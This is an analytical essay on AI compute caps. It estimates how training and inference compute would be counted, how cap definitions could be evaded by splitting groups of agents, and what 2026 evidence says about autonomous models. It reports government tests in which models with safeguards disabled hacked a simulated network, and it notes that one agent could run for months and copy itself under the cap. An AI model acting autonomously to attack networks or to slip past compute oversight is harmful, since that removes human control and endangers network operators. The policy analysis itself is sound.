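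In *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) point out that nobody can say how much of a teacher model's compute turns into ability in the student. A regulator might therefore leave teachers out of the count. The researchers would count computation that directly updates the student's weights, plus any that produces training material specific to the student at that moment. This rule excludes the teacher's own training but may include the work it does during the student's training.

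AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go by playing against itself, shows why the second part of the rule matters. By the study's estimate, it used about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP to search for each move and only 10^11 to train on the result, so a count of weight updates alone would miss more than 99 per cent of the compute. Modern reinforcement learning also has models generate many attempts before training on them, so a cap that covered only the updates would leave developers a lot of freedom.

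The same study gives an example in which careful counting makes almost no difference. When the Allen Institute for AI refined a 405-billion-weight model called Tülu to match people's preferences, the training updates and the related computation by an unchanged copy of the model took about 5 × 10^20 FLOP. Training the original model had taken about 4 × 10^25 FLOP. Erben and colleagues would let developers skip detailed tracking of minor techniques that together make up less than 20 per cent of the total, unless a regulator asked for it.

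In 2025, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, and writers from Google DeepMind argued that narrow counts of training compute were becoming less informative. When legislators drafted the AI Act, pre-training made up 90 to 99 per cent of training compute. Since then, developers have relied more on methods whose compute is left out of the usual count of pre-training and post-training. Meta distilled smaller Llama 4 models from a larger one called Behemoth. Generating synthetic data for Microsoft's phi-4 took about a quarter as much compute as pre-training the model, though Epoch AI calls this an extreme case. The makers of Kimi K2 used models to create entire practice environments, with tasks, tools and marking schemes.

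The usual totals also omit the compute used to train reward models, which OpenAI researchers partly credited for the company's gold-medal performance at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. No training count reflects the tools that a company adds after training. For example, Anthropic's Claude Code made an existing model much better at programming by connecting it to files, databases and other software.

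Counting everything would not give regulators an accurate measure of ability either, because researchers don't know how much each of these uses of compute contributes or how they interact. DistilBERT, an early distilled language model, kept 97 per cent of its teacher's performance with about 3 per cent of its teacher's training compute. Counting only DistilBERT's own training would greatly understate its ability, while including its teacher's training would give it a higher total than the teacher, even though it performed slightly worse.

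Aguirre chose 10^27 FLOP because it was more than any existing model had used, presumably according to estimates like Epoch AI's. Those estimates add up pre-training and post-training but leave out synthetic data generation and other supporting work, and Aguirre would count far more. Under his definitions, some models' totals may have been much closer to the cap in 2025 than their published totals were. A regulator that kept his number but counted less of the compute would be setting a looser cap.

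### Number formats and margins of error

The Forum and the Commission both count every operation equally, whatever the precision of the numbers. According to Erben and colleagues, a model trained with 32-bit numbers performs only slightly better than one trained with the same number of 16-bit operations, so equal counting tracks ability fairly well. A rule that converted everything to 16-bit equivalents would count an 8-bit operation as half, so a cap of 10^27 would allow 2 × 10^27 operations at 8 bits.

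A draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, would close this gap by counting either the actual operations or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*). If equivalence is proportional to the number of bits, 10^27 operations at 8 bits still count as 10^27, while 10^27 operations at 32 bits count as 2 × 10^27. Developers therefore can't lower their total by using less precise numbers or by packing several small calculations into one large operation.

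Even this rule may not suit very different hardware or methods. Some experimental networks use weights of about one bit and replace most multiplications with much simpler operations. Erben and colleagues estimate that adjusting the operation count for the energy saved would cut it almost fortyfold. They recommend counting the operations a network actually performs, but a regulator would still have to decide what qualifies as an operation.

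Estimates can also vary when everyone accepts the same rule. A developer can calculate the total from its chip use, or from the model's design by counting about six operations per weight for each training token. In 23 comparisons, Erben and colleagues found that the two methods differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. A run of 8 × 10^26 FLOP by one method might come to 1.1 × 10^27 by the other. They suggest reporting both figures and taking the geometric mean (the square root of their product), here about 9.5 × 10^26.

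Repeated calculations could make a similar difference. To save memory, developers often discard intermediate results during training and compute them again later. The forward pass, which turns an input into an output, uses two of the six operations per weight. Repeating all of it raises the total by a third, which would take a run of 8 × 10^26 FLOP over the cap.

The Commission accepts compute estimates within 30 per cent of the true figure, which is accurate enough to decide who must file a report. A cap would need a fixed estimation method and a rule on whether the margin of error counts against the developer. If developers had to stay below 10^27 FLOP even after adding 30 per cent to their estimates, the practical limit would be about 7.7 × 10^26 FLOP.

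These errors are small compared with the differences between counting rules. If a government adopted a narrow rule, specified the method and required detailed logs, developers and inspectors could probably agree on a model's total to within a few tens of per cent. Aguirre's claim that auditors would face little ambiguity is plausible for that kind of count, but much less so for his own definitions, which require auditors to trace influences across companies and judge whether a person's changes were significant. However, his broad rule, unlike a narrow one, would restrain a long series of AI-designed models.

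### How many agents fit under the inference cap

Aguirre applies the inference cap of 10^20 FLOP/s to a system of "connected neural networks and other software", so several models that work together share it. How much output the cap allows depends mainly on model size. Many large models use only some of their weights for each token, and only these active weights affect the compute count.

Consider a model with 10^12 active weights. At two operations per weight, it needs about 2 × 10^12 FLOP for each token. The cap then allows:

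10^20 FLOP/s ÷ (2 × 10^12 FLOP per token) = 5 × 10^7 tokens per second

An AI agent is a model that works through a task by itself, usually with software tools. If each agent produces 50 tokens a second, about seven times Aguirre's estimate of the speed of human thought, a million agents could run within the cap. Agents on long tasks need more compute than the simple formula gives, because it omits most of the work of processing their earlier text.

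These figures assume chips that are never idle. At 10 per cent utilisation, a cluster with a top speed of 10^20 FLOP/s would support only 100,000 such agents. The number of agents the law would allow at that utilisation depends on the counting rule. The formal definition of Inference Compute Rate covers only computations that could affect an output, so a company could add chips until it was running a million agents. The appendixes also suggest using the cluster's total speed as an approximation, which would count idle capacity and limit the company to 100,000 agents.

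Number formats also matter for an inference cap, because companies often run finished models on 8-bit or 4-bit numbers. If a regulator converted operations to 16-bit equivalents, the same cap could allow twice as many agents on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers, and four times as many on 4-bit numbers.

Either total would be a very large workforce. Scher and colleagues think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to frontier AI research. If the agents were competent researchers, a single system under the cap could run more of them than there are people with those skills, and they could work continuously. Whether they would be competent depends on their training and on how much they reason before they act.

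One agent in this example uses 10^14 FLOP/s, a millionth of the cap. At 10 per cent utilisation, it needs the equivalent of one H100 in the cluster. It could run for months, write and execute software, spend money and start copies of itself without coming near the limit. To reach the cap by speeding up, it would have to generate 50 million tokens a second, each depending on the one before, and no current chip can generate a single stream of text nearly that fast.

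The inference cap therefore limits the size and speed of a group of agents, but not how autonomous each one is. To stop a single agent of this kind, the cap would have to be below 10^14 FLOP/s. The top gaming card on sale in 2024 could already perform more than three times that many operations a second, so the cap would cover computers in people's homes. It would also stop a harmless chatbot of the same size from answering at the same speed.

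The reporting threshold of 10^18 FLOP/s would do little to detect small groups of agents. A company could run 10,000 of these agents without reporting their speed, or 1,000 if the regulator counted the cluster's full speed and the agents used only 10 per cent of it. The company would still have to report the model if training it took more than 10^25 FLOP.

### When many agents make one system

A popular chatbot may answer a million people at once. If each conversation uses 10^14 FLOP/s, the whole service runs at 10^20 FLOP/s. Under the formal definition, the service is far below the cap because each conversation is a separate series of outputs that doesn't affect the others. Under the approximation based on the cluster's total speed, the service is right at the limit. To grow, the company would have to split its chips into separate clusters, which would cost money without improving safety.

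Suppose instead that a million agents report to one AI manager, which reads all their reports once an hour and issues new instructions. In that hour the agents perform 3.6 × 10^23 operations, any of which might affect the instructions. Dividing by 3,600 seconds gives 10^20 FLOP/s. The rate would be the same if the manager read the reports once a day, because each set of instructions would then depend on a full day of work. The agents' work counts if it can influence the next output, however often they report.

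This definition makes it harder to evade the cap by splitting up a group. If two groups each run at 6 × 10^19 FLOP/s and exchange a short summary every evening, they count as one system running at 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP/s, which is illegal. They still count as connected if an employee carries the summary across on a memory stick. They become separate only if the employee changes the summary significantly, which an inspector would find very hard to verify.

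Taken literally, though, the definition connects almost everything. Agents from different companies already read the same websites, answer one another's emails and contribute to the same software projects, and any of these contacts could change what an agent does next. Before long, most of the world's agents might belong to one system that exceeded the cap, with no single company responsible, so a workable rule would have to ignore weak connections.

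Regulators could look at how much data passes between machines. In their draft treaty, Scher and colleagues treat chips as one cluster if they are in the same place, have connections between machines that carry more than 25 gigabits a second in total, or are networked to work on something together. A data limit works well for finding training clusters, because chips that train a large model together have to exchange huge quantities of numbers. It works badly for agents that communicate in words. At about four characters per token, a million agents each writing 50 tokens a second produce roughly 1.6 gigabits a second, so they could send all of it to a distant data centre and stay far below the limit.

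Another approach would be to add up the compute used by all the agents that one company or person directs toward a common goal. This would distinguish the chatbot's users from the manager's workforce, and it resembles how courts decide whether several firms are really one business. But the inspector might not know what goals the company had given its agents. Two companies could also let their agents cooperate closely while each claimed to direct only its own.

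Inspectors would have to learn which agents read which messages, and why, to apply either the causal definition or a test of common purpose. But Aguirre has promised that oversight could work from the amount of computation alone, without access to data or models. He could keep that promise by treating each cluster as one system, but the cap would then limit chatbots that serve unconnected users and miss groups of agents spread across several clusters. Scher and colleagues leave inference uncapped in their treaty and focus on stopping dangerous models before anyone trains them, partly because they expect controls on inference to be more invasive.

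## Whether AI trained under the caps can already work autonomously

The second premise in the case for caps is that autonomous general AI needs more compute than the caps allow. For years outsiders could only guess how much compute the best models took, because their developers kept the figures secret. On 4 December 2026 Anthropic published a figure for its models that was lower than outsiders had generally assumed.

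### The training compute of current models

Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier of AI capabilities. Aguirre's cap is more than ten times higher. Many of the models used considerably less than 10^26 FLOP, and the figure covers reinforcement learning as well as pre-training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a discussion thread on the forum LessWrong. Most stayed below 10^26 FLOP even though Anthropic had said in March 2025 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 FLOP model but future models would be much bigger, in a statement that Willison (2025) posted on his blog.

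Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, said a regulatory threshold of 10^26 FLOP would miss some capable models because much of the recent gain in ability came from better algorithms, the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Anthropic called that number a starting point when it supported SB 53, California's law on advanced AI. Since June 2026 it has recommended that regulatory duties begin at 10^25 FLOP, a hundredth of the compute at which Aguirre would forbid training. It expects the change to affect its own models more than most rivals', because it thinks it trains more efficiently.

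The models that "most" leaves out may be the strongest ones. Vladimir Nesov, who estimates the compute of AI models from chip supplies and prices, replied in the same LessWrong thread that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, could well have used more than 10^26 FLOP. He guesses about 3 × 10^26 for Claude Fable 5.0, and about 1.5 × 10^27 for a larger model that Anthropic plans to start training in January 2027. These are one person's guesses, and Anthropic's disclosure had just led him to lower his estimate for another Claude model.

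Anyone can estimate training compute more accurately for an open-weight model, because its developer releases the weights and usually publishes the model's size and the amount of training data. Assuming six operations per active weight for each token, DeepSeek-V3 (37 billion active weights, 14.8 trillion training tokens) took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, and Kimi K2 (32 billion active weights, 15.5 trillion tokens) took about 3 × 10^24.

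| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 (2025, open weights) | 3 × 10^24 | Size and training data |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024, open weights) | 3.3 × 10^24 | Size and training data |
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024, open weights) | 4 × 10^25 | Size and training data |
| Most Claude models released in 2026 | Below 10^26 | Anthropic's disclosure |
| Claude Fable 5.0 (2026) | 3 × 10^26 | Nesov's guess |
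| *Aguirre's training cap* | *10^27* | |
| Anthropic's next large model (planned) | 1.5 × 10^27 | Nesov's guess |

The table leaves out OpenAI's strongest models because there is no comparable figure for them. This matters because some of the most striking evidence about autonomous AI, discussed later, comes from OpenAI's models.

A broader counting rule would raise the totals. Nesov suspects that one of the Claude Opus models learned partly from a larger Mythos model. If training used 9 × 10^25 FLOP for the student and 3 × 10^26 for the teacher, the student's total under Aguirre's definition would be about 3.9 × 10^26, plus the compute the teacher used to produce training material. That is still well below the cap, but the total could exceed it if regulators counted every earlier model that wrote some of the code or data. Under any narrower rule that regulators have adopted, the Claude models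 in the disclosure are legal by a wide margin.

### Why pre-training reveals so little about ability

OpenAI also published data about its models in late 2026. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies track their progress by how well their models predict text after pre-training. To measure this, a researcher takes a text the model has never seen and calculates the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each correct token. The average over all the tokens is the loss. A model that always gave the correct token a 40 per cent chance would have a loss of 0.92. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. Here it would be 2.5, as if the model were choosing at random among two and a half tokens.

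Pachocki suggested that each company adopt limits based partly on loss, and stop at each limit until it understood its models well enough to continue. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Kaplan replied by using OpenAI's own models to show how much loss fails to measure. Kaplan compared their losses with their scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one number.

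The index uses the method from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025). The method estimates each model's ability and each test's difficulty on a single scale, so two models can be compared even if they were never given the same test. On Epoch AI's scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) is at 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) is at 150. The last column below gives the public scores from Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*.

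| Model | Pre-training loss | Anthropic's score | Epoch AI's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.90 | 127 | 128–130 |
| o1 | 0.90 | 142.5 | 142 |
| o3 | 0.90 | 149 | 147 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.88 | 137 | 137 |

According to the online note *Epoch AI*, the two sets of scores are not directly comparable because Anthropic added hundreds of its own tests. But both sets put the four models in the same order and show a gain of roughly 20 points from GPT-4o to o3, with almost no change in loss.

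The likely reason is that the three models started from the same pre-trained network. AI Futures Project's best guess, in *Making sense of OpenAI's models*, is that OpenAI made its reasoning models by further training an existing base model, partly with reinforcement learning on problems that a computer could mark. This training strengthens habits such as splitting a problem into steps or going back to fix an error, but researchers measure loss on the base model, before this further training. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have nearly the same loss but score 130, 133 and 140.

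A cap on total training compute has an advantage over a limit on loss because it includes the compute used for reinforcement learning. But the cap counts every operation equally, and for several years an operation spent on reinforcement learning added far more ability than one spent on a larger pre-training run. GPT-4.5 was larger than GPT-4o and had a lower loss, but it scored about ten points below o3. A cap low enough to stop GPT-4.5 could easily have allowed the more capable o3. Kaplan worries that a limit on pre-training alone would push companies toward smaller base models with heavier and possibly less safe post-training. A cap on total compute would create a weaker form of the same incentive, since developers would look for whatever added the most ability per operation.

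Moonshot's open-weight model Kimi K2 scored 140 on its release in July 2025, and by November a version with more training in reasoning scored 145. DeepSeek-V3.2, an open-weight descendant of DeepSeek-V3, reached almost the same score in December. OpenAI's o1 had scored 142 a year earlier. Pre-training each of these Chinese models took about one three-hundredth of the compute that Aguirre's cap allows.

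Supporters of caps can point out that reinforcement learning uses more and more compute. OpenAI's *Introducing o3 and o4-mini* says that large-scale reinforcement learning improves performance as compute increases, just as pre-training does. If so, it will use up a growing share of any fixed amount of compute, and the early gains that took little compute won't recur. Scores have kept rising quickly so far, however. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before, around the time reasoning models appeared. In November 2026, a post in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a long-running LessWrong thread, broke the trend down by company. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, and Anthropic's did so only in late 2025, as one would expect if each company's speed-up began when it scaled up reinforcement learning. Others attribute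 Anthropic's speed-up to AI agents helping with the research.

Pre-training has also become important again. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI's losses barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and then fell sharply in the models up to GPT-6.2. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the data and found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the acceleration is partly an artefact of OpenAI measuring loss on a small sample of its own code. If the acceleration is real, its cause matters because a cap does not slow progress that comes from better methods. McCandlish's account suggests that better methods produced much of the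 improvement, at least at Anthropic.

### How long agents can work alone

The usual measure of an agent's autonomy is its time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete with a given reliability, usually 50 or 80 per cent. A task's length is the time it takes skilled people. By 2026 the best models had mastered most of the software tasks that METR, a group that evaluates AI models, used for its 50 per cent measure, according to *My picture of the present in AI*. At 80 per cent reliability the best public models managed tasks of a little over an hour, and an AI that fails one in five tasks of that length is too unreliable to run a research hospital.

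The figures depend heavily on how much compute the tester lets the agent use. Most tests stop an agent after a fixed number of tokens. In *More compute, more capability*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, raised that limit in steps and measured success at each level. It tested leading models on cybersecurity, software engineering, mathematics, academic questions and healthcare. An agent could use the extra tokens in one long attempt, which gave it time to notice and fix its mistakes, or in several separate attempts.

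| Tests | Token budget | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Software engineering | From 1 million to 10 million | Performance rose by about 25% |
| Mathematics and academic questions | From 1 million to 5 million | Performance rose by about 22% |
| Narrow cybersecurity tasks | Above 10 million | Agents solved about 8% of tasks only at this level |
| Healthcare | Above the usual limit | No further gain |

The effect on time horizons was larger. The best models had an 80 per cent time horizon of about two hours on narrow cybersecurity tasks with 2.5 million tokens per task, and about 14 hours with 50 million. Newer models gained more from the extra tokens than older ones, so tests with a low token limit also understated the rate of progress. Over the past year, the trend in time horizons was about 60 per cent steeper at the higher limit.

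A low token limit mainly rules out long tasks. For 211 software tasks and 78 cybersecurity tasks, AISI compared the time a skilled person needed with the fewest tokens any agent had used to succeed. Doubling the human time multiplied the tokens by 1.6 to 2. On a simulated network attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, no model succeeded with a budget of less than 30 million tokens. In another test, where agents rebuild existing programs from scratch, a recent model used up to a billion tokens to make progress that would have taken a human engineer weeks.

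These budgets are far below Aguirre's inference cap. For the model with 10^12 active weights discussed earlier, 50 million tokens take about 10^20 FLOP, and the cap would let a system perform that many operations every second. A single H100 at 40 per cent utilisation could do the same work in about three days. Long tasks actually take somewhat more compute than this, but a small company could still afford it. A developer that reached the training cap could therefore keep getting better results from its finished model for a long time without coming near the inference cap.

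In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the 20-hour attack, whose target was a small, weakly defended company network. The institute then built tougher networks, and these have produced the clearest evidence of autonomy. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models broke into the toughest network without human help in every run they completed, though nobody had deliberately left a way in. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, and the quickest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and about $50 of compute, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

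The test was easier than attacking a real company, where alert staff might have stopped the models. The simulation had no security team to notice an intruder, and a setup error gave the models a head start. The institute also switched off the safeguards that normally make the models refuse such work, so the result is weak evidence of what the public can do with them. That was still the right condition for testing the argument from rivals, because a hostile government that trained its own model would leave such safeguards out. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded to the result by telling organisations to reassess their resilience at once.

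### Breadth and expert ability

Generality is the least disputed of the three properties. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scores 166 on the Epoch index, Claude Fable 5.1 scores 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol scores 162. Their scores in individual fields are close to their overall scores. For example, GPT-6 Astra scores 170 in mathematics and 164 in software, and Fable 5.1 scores 167 in software. These models are general and only slightly better at some subjects than others, unlike a specialised program such as AlphaFold.

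They also handle work that no benchmark covers. Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, asked Claude Fable 5.2 to hack some hardware, start a profitable business, reconstruct a famously hard humanities course and do original academic research. According to *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he called the result "almost" AGI, or "jagged AGI", meaning that the model is excellent at some tasks and surprisingly poor at others that seem no harder. AISI found that progress from one model to the next was also uneven, with newer models doing worse than the ones they replaced on 10 to 30 per cent of tasks, depending on the task set.

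Whether such models work at an expert's level depends on the kind of work. In February 2026 Anson Ho, a senior researcher at Epoch AI, tried to get AI to take over his work, and it failed at every task he gave it. Epoch AI then built a larger set of tasks that its staff regularly do, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and graded the models by the standards it applies to people. These tasks require a model to find the relevant background and choose its tools, both of which ordinary benchmarks mostly supply. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each met about 65 per cent of the requirements on average.

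A month later the group tested six models, including newer versions of both. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 per cent. None of the six met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models reached the contractor standard when analysing a data centre. In research, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and had trouble identifying the important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people.

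This is the strongest evidence that current models fall short of autonomous general AI. An employee who gets four-fifths of a report right but can't tell which fifth is wrong needs a supervisor, and a system that needs supervision is not very autonomous. It is fair to hold the models to this standard because Aguirre's definition requires expert ability, though most people would also fail to meet it outside their own field.

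More compute during use would probably not close this gap quickly. AISI found the largest gains where an agent could check its own work, for example by running its code or testing an attack, and expects smaller gains where feedback is missing, slow or unreliable. An intruder knows at once whether a password has worked, but a researcher choosing which finding to put first gets no such feedback. AI may therefore become expert at attacking networks well before it becomes expert at most professional work. That would weaken the case for caps, because network attacks are among the main reasons a country would want autonomous AI for its defence.

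### Two views of how much compute general AI needs

Current models show what AI can do with a given amount of compute, but not how little compute would be enough. Estimates of that minimum differ enormously. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues for a very low figure, giving a 75 per cent chance that a single gaming computer from January 2023 could run, at human speed, an AI as capable as the mathematician John von Neumann. His estimate is for running such an AI, not training it, and assumes that someone has found the right algorithm and spent a few years making it efficient.

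Byrnes treats the human brain's computation as an upper limit on what such an AI would need. Joe Carlsmith had estimated that between 10^13 and 10^15 signals cross the brain's synapses each second and that each is worth between 1 and 100 FLOP, which gives a range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. Byrnes argues for the low end of both estimates, with at most 10^14 signals per second and about 1 FLOP for each, or 10^14 FLOP/s. He thinks the true requirement could be lower still, perhaps by a factor of a hundred, because a program can carry out the brain's method directly without imitating every cell. He compares this to multiplying two numbers, which is much faster to do directly than by simulating each transistor in a pocket calculator.

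Memory could be a tighter limit than speed, since the brain has around 100 trillion synapses. But Byrnes argues that the brain holds at most about 100 billion bits of learned information, which would fit in the memory of a gaming graphics card.

When Byrnes wrote, 108 forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus had given a median of 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s for an AI that matches people, five years after someone first demonstrates one. That is 3,000 times his estimate, although he thinks their question set a lower bar. Aguirre took part and argued for high numbers, citing the minimum energy that physics requires for each step of a computation. But the forecasters' median is still more than 300 times lower than the inference cap he later proposed. Within that limit for one system, several hundred human-level systems could run at human speed if the forecasters were right, or a million if Byrnes is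 right.

Training compute is harder to estimate. A brain that performs 10^14 operations a second for thirty years performs about 10^23 in total, a ten-thousandth of Aguirre's training cap. An estimate based on language models would be far higher. Byrnes notes that the ratio of training compute to running compute is about ten million times higher for language models than for brains, and says he has no great explanation. Evolution may have done much of the brain's training in advance, but he doubts that it contributed anything a small team of programmers couldn't work out.

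People who expect AGI to need much larger runs usually extrapolate from past language models. Each full step in OpenAI's GPT series, up to GPT-4, took roughly 100 times as much compute as the one before. Another such step from GPT-4 would take 2 × 10^27 FLOP, twice the cap, and two would take 2 × 10^29. On this view, larger training runs have fixed weaknesses like those that remain in today's models, and the cap would stop developers just short of fixing the rest. The companies' plans support this to some extent. McCandlish says that compute remains an important foundation for AI development, and Anthropic's next large model will use about five times as much compute as Fable 5.0 if Nesov is right about its size.

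The 2026 evidence counts against the higher figures, at least as estimates of a minimum. Anthropic reached the frontier with less than 10^26 FLOP, about five times the compute of GPT-4, whereas the old rule of thumb was a hundredfold increase per generation. Reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and better methods made up the difference. Byrnes's figure remains speculative because nobody has the algorithm it assumes, and he is confident that an AI of von Neumann's ability will need important new ideas. The two sides disagree mostly about whether such ideas will arrive before companies reach that ability by scaling up current methods. A cap protects against AI built by scaling, but it might do nothing against AI built on a new and much more efficient algorithm.

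Byrnes is sceptical of the reply that the owners of big data centres could keep control of everyone else because a larger AI will always be smarter than a smaller one. He argues that whether an AI can design a deadly pandemic depends on how able it is, not on whether a more able one exists elsewhere. The owners of the stronger AI may also fail to use it to protect the world, just as governments fail to deal with dangers they already understand.

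### Where this leaves autonomous general AI

Nobody has shown that a model trained under the cap meets Aguirre's full definition of AGI, which requires matching top experts at practically every intellectual task. Epoch AI's results suggest that the best models are still some way from meeting it. So under that definition, the premise that autonomous general AI needs more than 10^27 FLOP has not been disproved.

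That sense is too strict for the argument from rivals. To attack a power grid, a country needs an AI that can find its way into a well-protected network without help, even if it can't plan research or design graphics. Such AI exists. It is still unclear whether it can be trained under the cap, because AISI got its result with OpenAI's models, whose training compute is unknown, and has yet to report a test of another company's models on the same network. But Claude Fable 5.1 scores within two points of GPT-6 Astra on the Epoch index and higher on software. If Nesov's guess for Fable 5.0 is roughly right, a model of about that ability can be trained with less than a third of the compute the cap allows, and he thinks newer methods could cut the requirement by another factor of three.

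A developer can therefore probably stay under Aguirre's cap and still train an AI that works alone for hours, covers most subjects and attacks computer networks at an expert's level. The second premise is probably already false for AI of this kind. In the LessWrong thread, backslashN called Anthropic's disclosure "really bad news" for most proposed agreements that rely on verifying compute. Aguirre had conceded the same about less powerful AGI in 2025, but he could then treat it as a future problem for liability and licensing to solve.

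### Where this leaves superintelligence

The premise is more plausible for superintelligence. No AI today, however much compute it took, is far more capable than people at nearly everything, and the weaknesses Epoch AI found in AI's ability to do research are the same ones that would hold back an AI trying to design its own successor. If Anthropic's next large model does need 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP, the cap would also take effect at a useful time, because it would forbid the first generation of models larger than those whose behaviour people have had a chance to study.

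But this only shows that nobody has yet built superintelligence with 10^27 FLOP. No experiment or theory indicates that superintelligence starts at that number. Progress over the last two years is a reason for caution about assuming it does, since o3 scored about 20 points higher than GPT-4o without any improvement in pre-training.

Superintelligence could also emerge without a larger model. The inference cap would allow a million agents of the size discussed earlier to work together, each at several times the speed of human thought. Today such a group would mostly multiply its members' tendencies to settle on their first ideas and to prefer their own work to better alternatives. If developers trained away those faults under the cap, a million expert agents that never tired and shared everything they learned could outperform any human institution at most intellectual work, even if none was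 smarter than the best human in its field.

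## How better training methods weaken a fixed cap

The third premise in the case for caps is that the AI they are meant to prevent will keep needing more compute than they allow, for long enough to matter. A fixed cap limits the number of operations in a training run, but developers can still get more out of each operation by filtering the training data better, redesigning the network or finding a more productive kind of reinforcement learning. Researchers call such improvements algorithmic progress, whether they come from methods or from data. They are a large part of why some of Anthropic's best models of 2026 took less than a tenth of the compute Aguirre would permit.

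### What a cap is worth after a few years

To put a number on algorithmic progress, researchers ask how much compute an older set of methods would have needed to produce an equally able model. That amount is the model's effective compute. If methods become three times as efficient in a year, a run of 10^27 FLOP at the end of the year is as good as a run of 3 × 10^27 at the start. With a constant yearly gain *g*, a cap of *C* is worth this much after *t* years:

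effective compute allowed = C × g^t

The table applies the formula to Aguirre's training cap, using the two best-known estimates of the yearly gain.

| Years after the cap begins | Threefold gains | Sixfold gains |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^27 | 10^27 |
| 1 | 3 × 10^27 | 6 × 10^27 |
| 2 | 9 × 10^27 | 3.6 × 10^28 |
| 3 | 2.7 × 10^28 | 2.2 × 10^29 |
| 5 | 2.4 × 10^29 | 7.8 × 10^30 |

The formula also gives the time until an ability that is out of reach comes within the cap. If the ability needs *N* FLOP with today's methods, the wait in years is:

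t = log(N ÷ C) ÷ log(g)

If better training methods cut the compute needed threefold each year, an ability that needs 10^27 FLOP today would fit under a cap of 10^26 after 2.1 years and under a cap of 10^24 after 6.3 years. If they cut it sixfold each year, the delays would be 1.3 and 3.9 years. The delay depends only on the ratio of the compute needed to the cap, so Aguirre's cap of 10^27 FLOP would delay an AI that needs 10^28 FLOP by the same 2.1 or 1.3 years. Making a cap ten times stricter therefore adds 1.3 to 2.1 years, however strict it was before.

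In practice, gains from better training methods differ from one ability to another, and they can't continue forever, because any task must require some minimum of computation. Nobody knows the minimum for expert-level thinking, though judging by the human brain, it may be far below 10^27 FLOP.

### How fast methods have improved

In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues compared models from 2012 to 2023 by how well they predicted text. The compute needed to predict text equally well halved about every eight months, which is close to a threefold gain in efficiency each year. This estimate covers only pre-training.

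The sixfold estimate comes from Ho and colleagues' common scale for AI tests, which they fitted to 1,324 scores by 179 models on 38 tests. They used one equation:

expected score = σ(a × (ability − difficulty))

Here σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 100 per cent, and *a* sets how steeply scores on a particular test rise with ability. A model whose ability equals the test's difficulty scores 50 per cent. The best models gained about 0.55 units a year on this scale, roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Part of that gain came from larger training runs, but the researchers estimate that better methods also cut the compute needed for a given ability about sixfold a year.

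Sixfold is probably the better figure for judging a cap, because the tests reflect the effects of reinforcement learning as well as pre-training. But it is also less certain, because a single number can't fully describe a model and companies specialise. Claude models did better than the equation predicted on a programming test and worse on one that involved images. A company that tuned its models to popular tests would also appear to have made more algorithmic progress than it had.

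METR published two analyses in November 2026 that bear on whether progress has since sped up. In one, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham found that OpenAI's pre-training loss began to fall seven times faster early in the year. They had the loss and release date of 13 models but not their training compute, so they couldn't separate the effect of better methods from that of larger runs. Broader measures of ability show no matching acceleration. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR researchers suggested in December that this discrepancy might arise because models differ in how well they use extra output tokens. That is still a hypothesis, and OpenAI's loss curve remains weak evidence about *g*.

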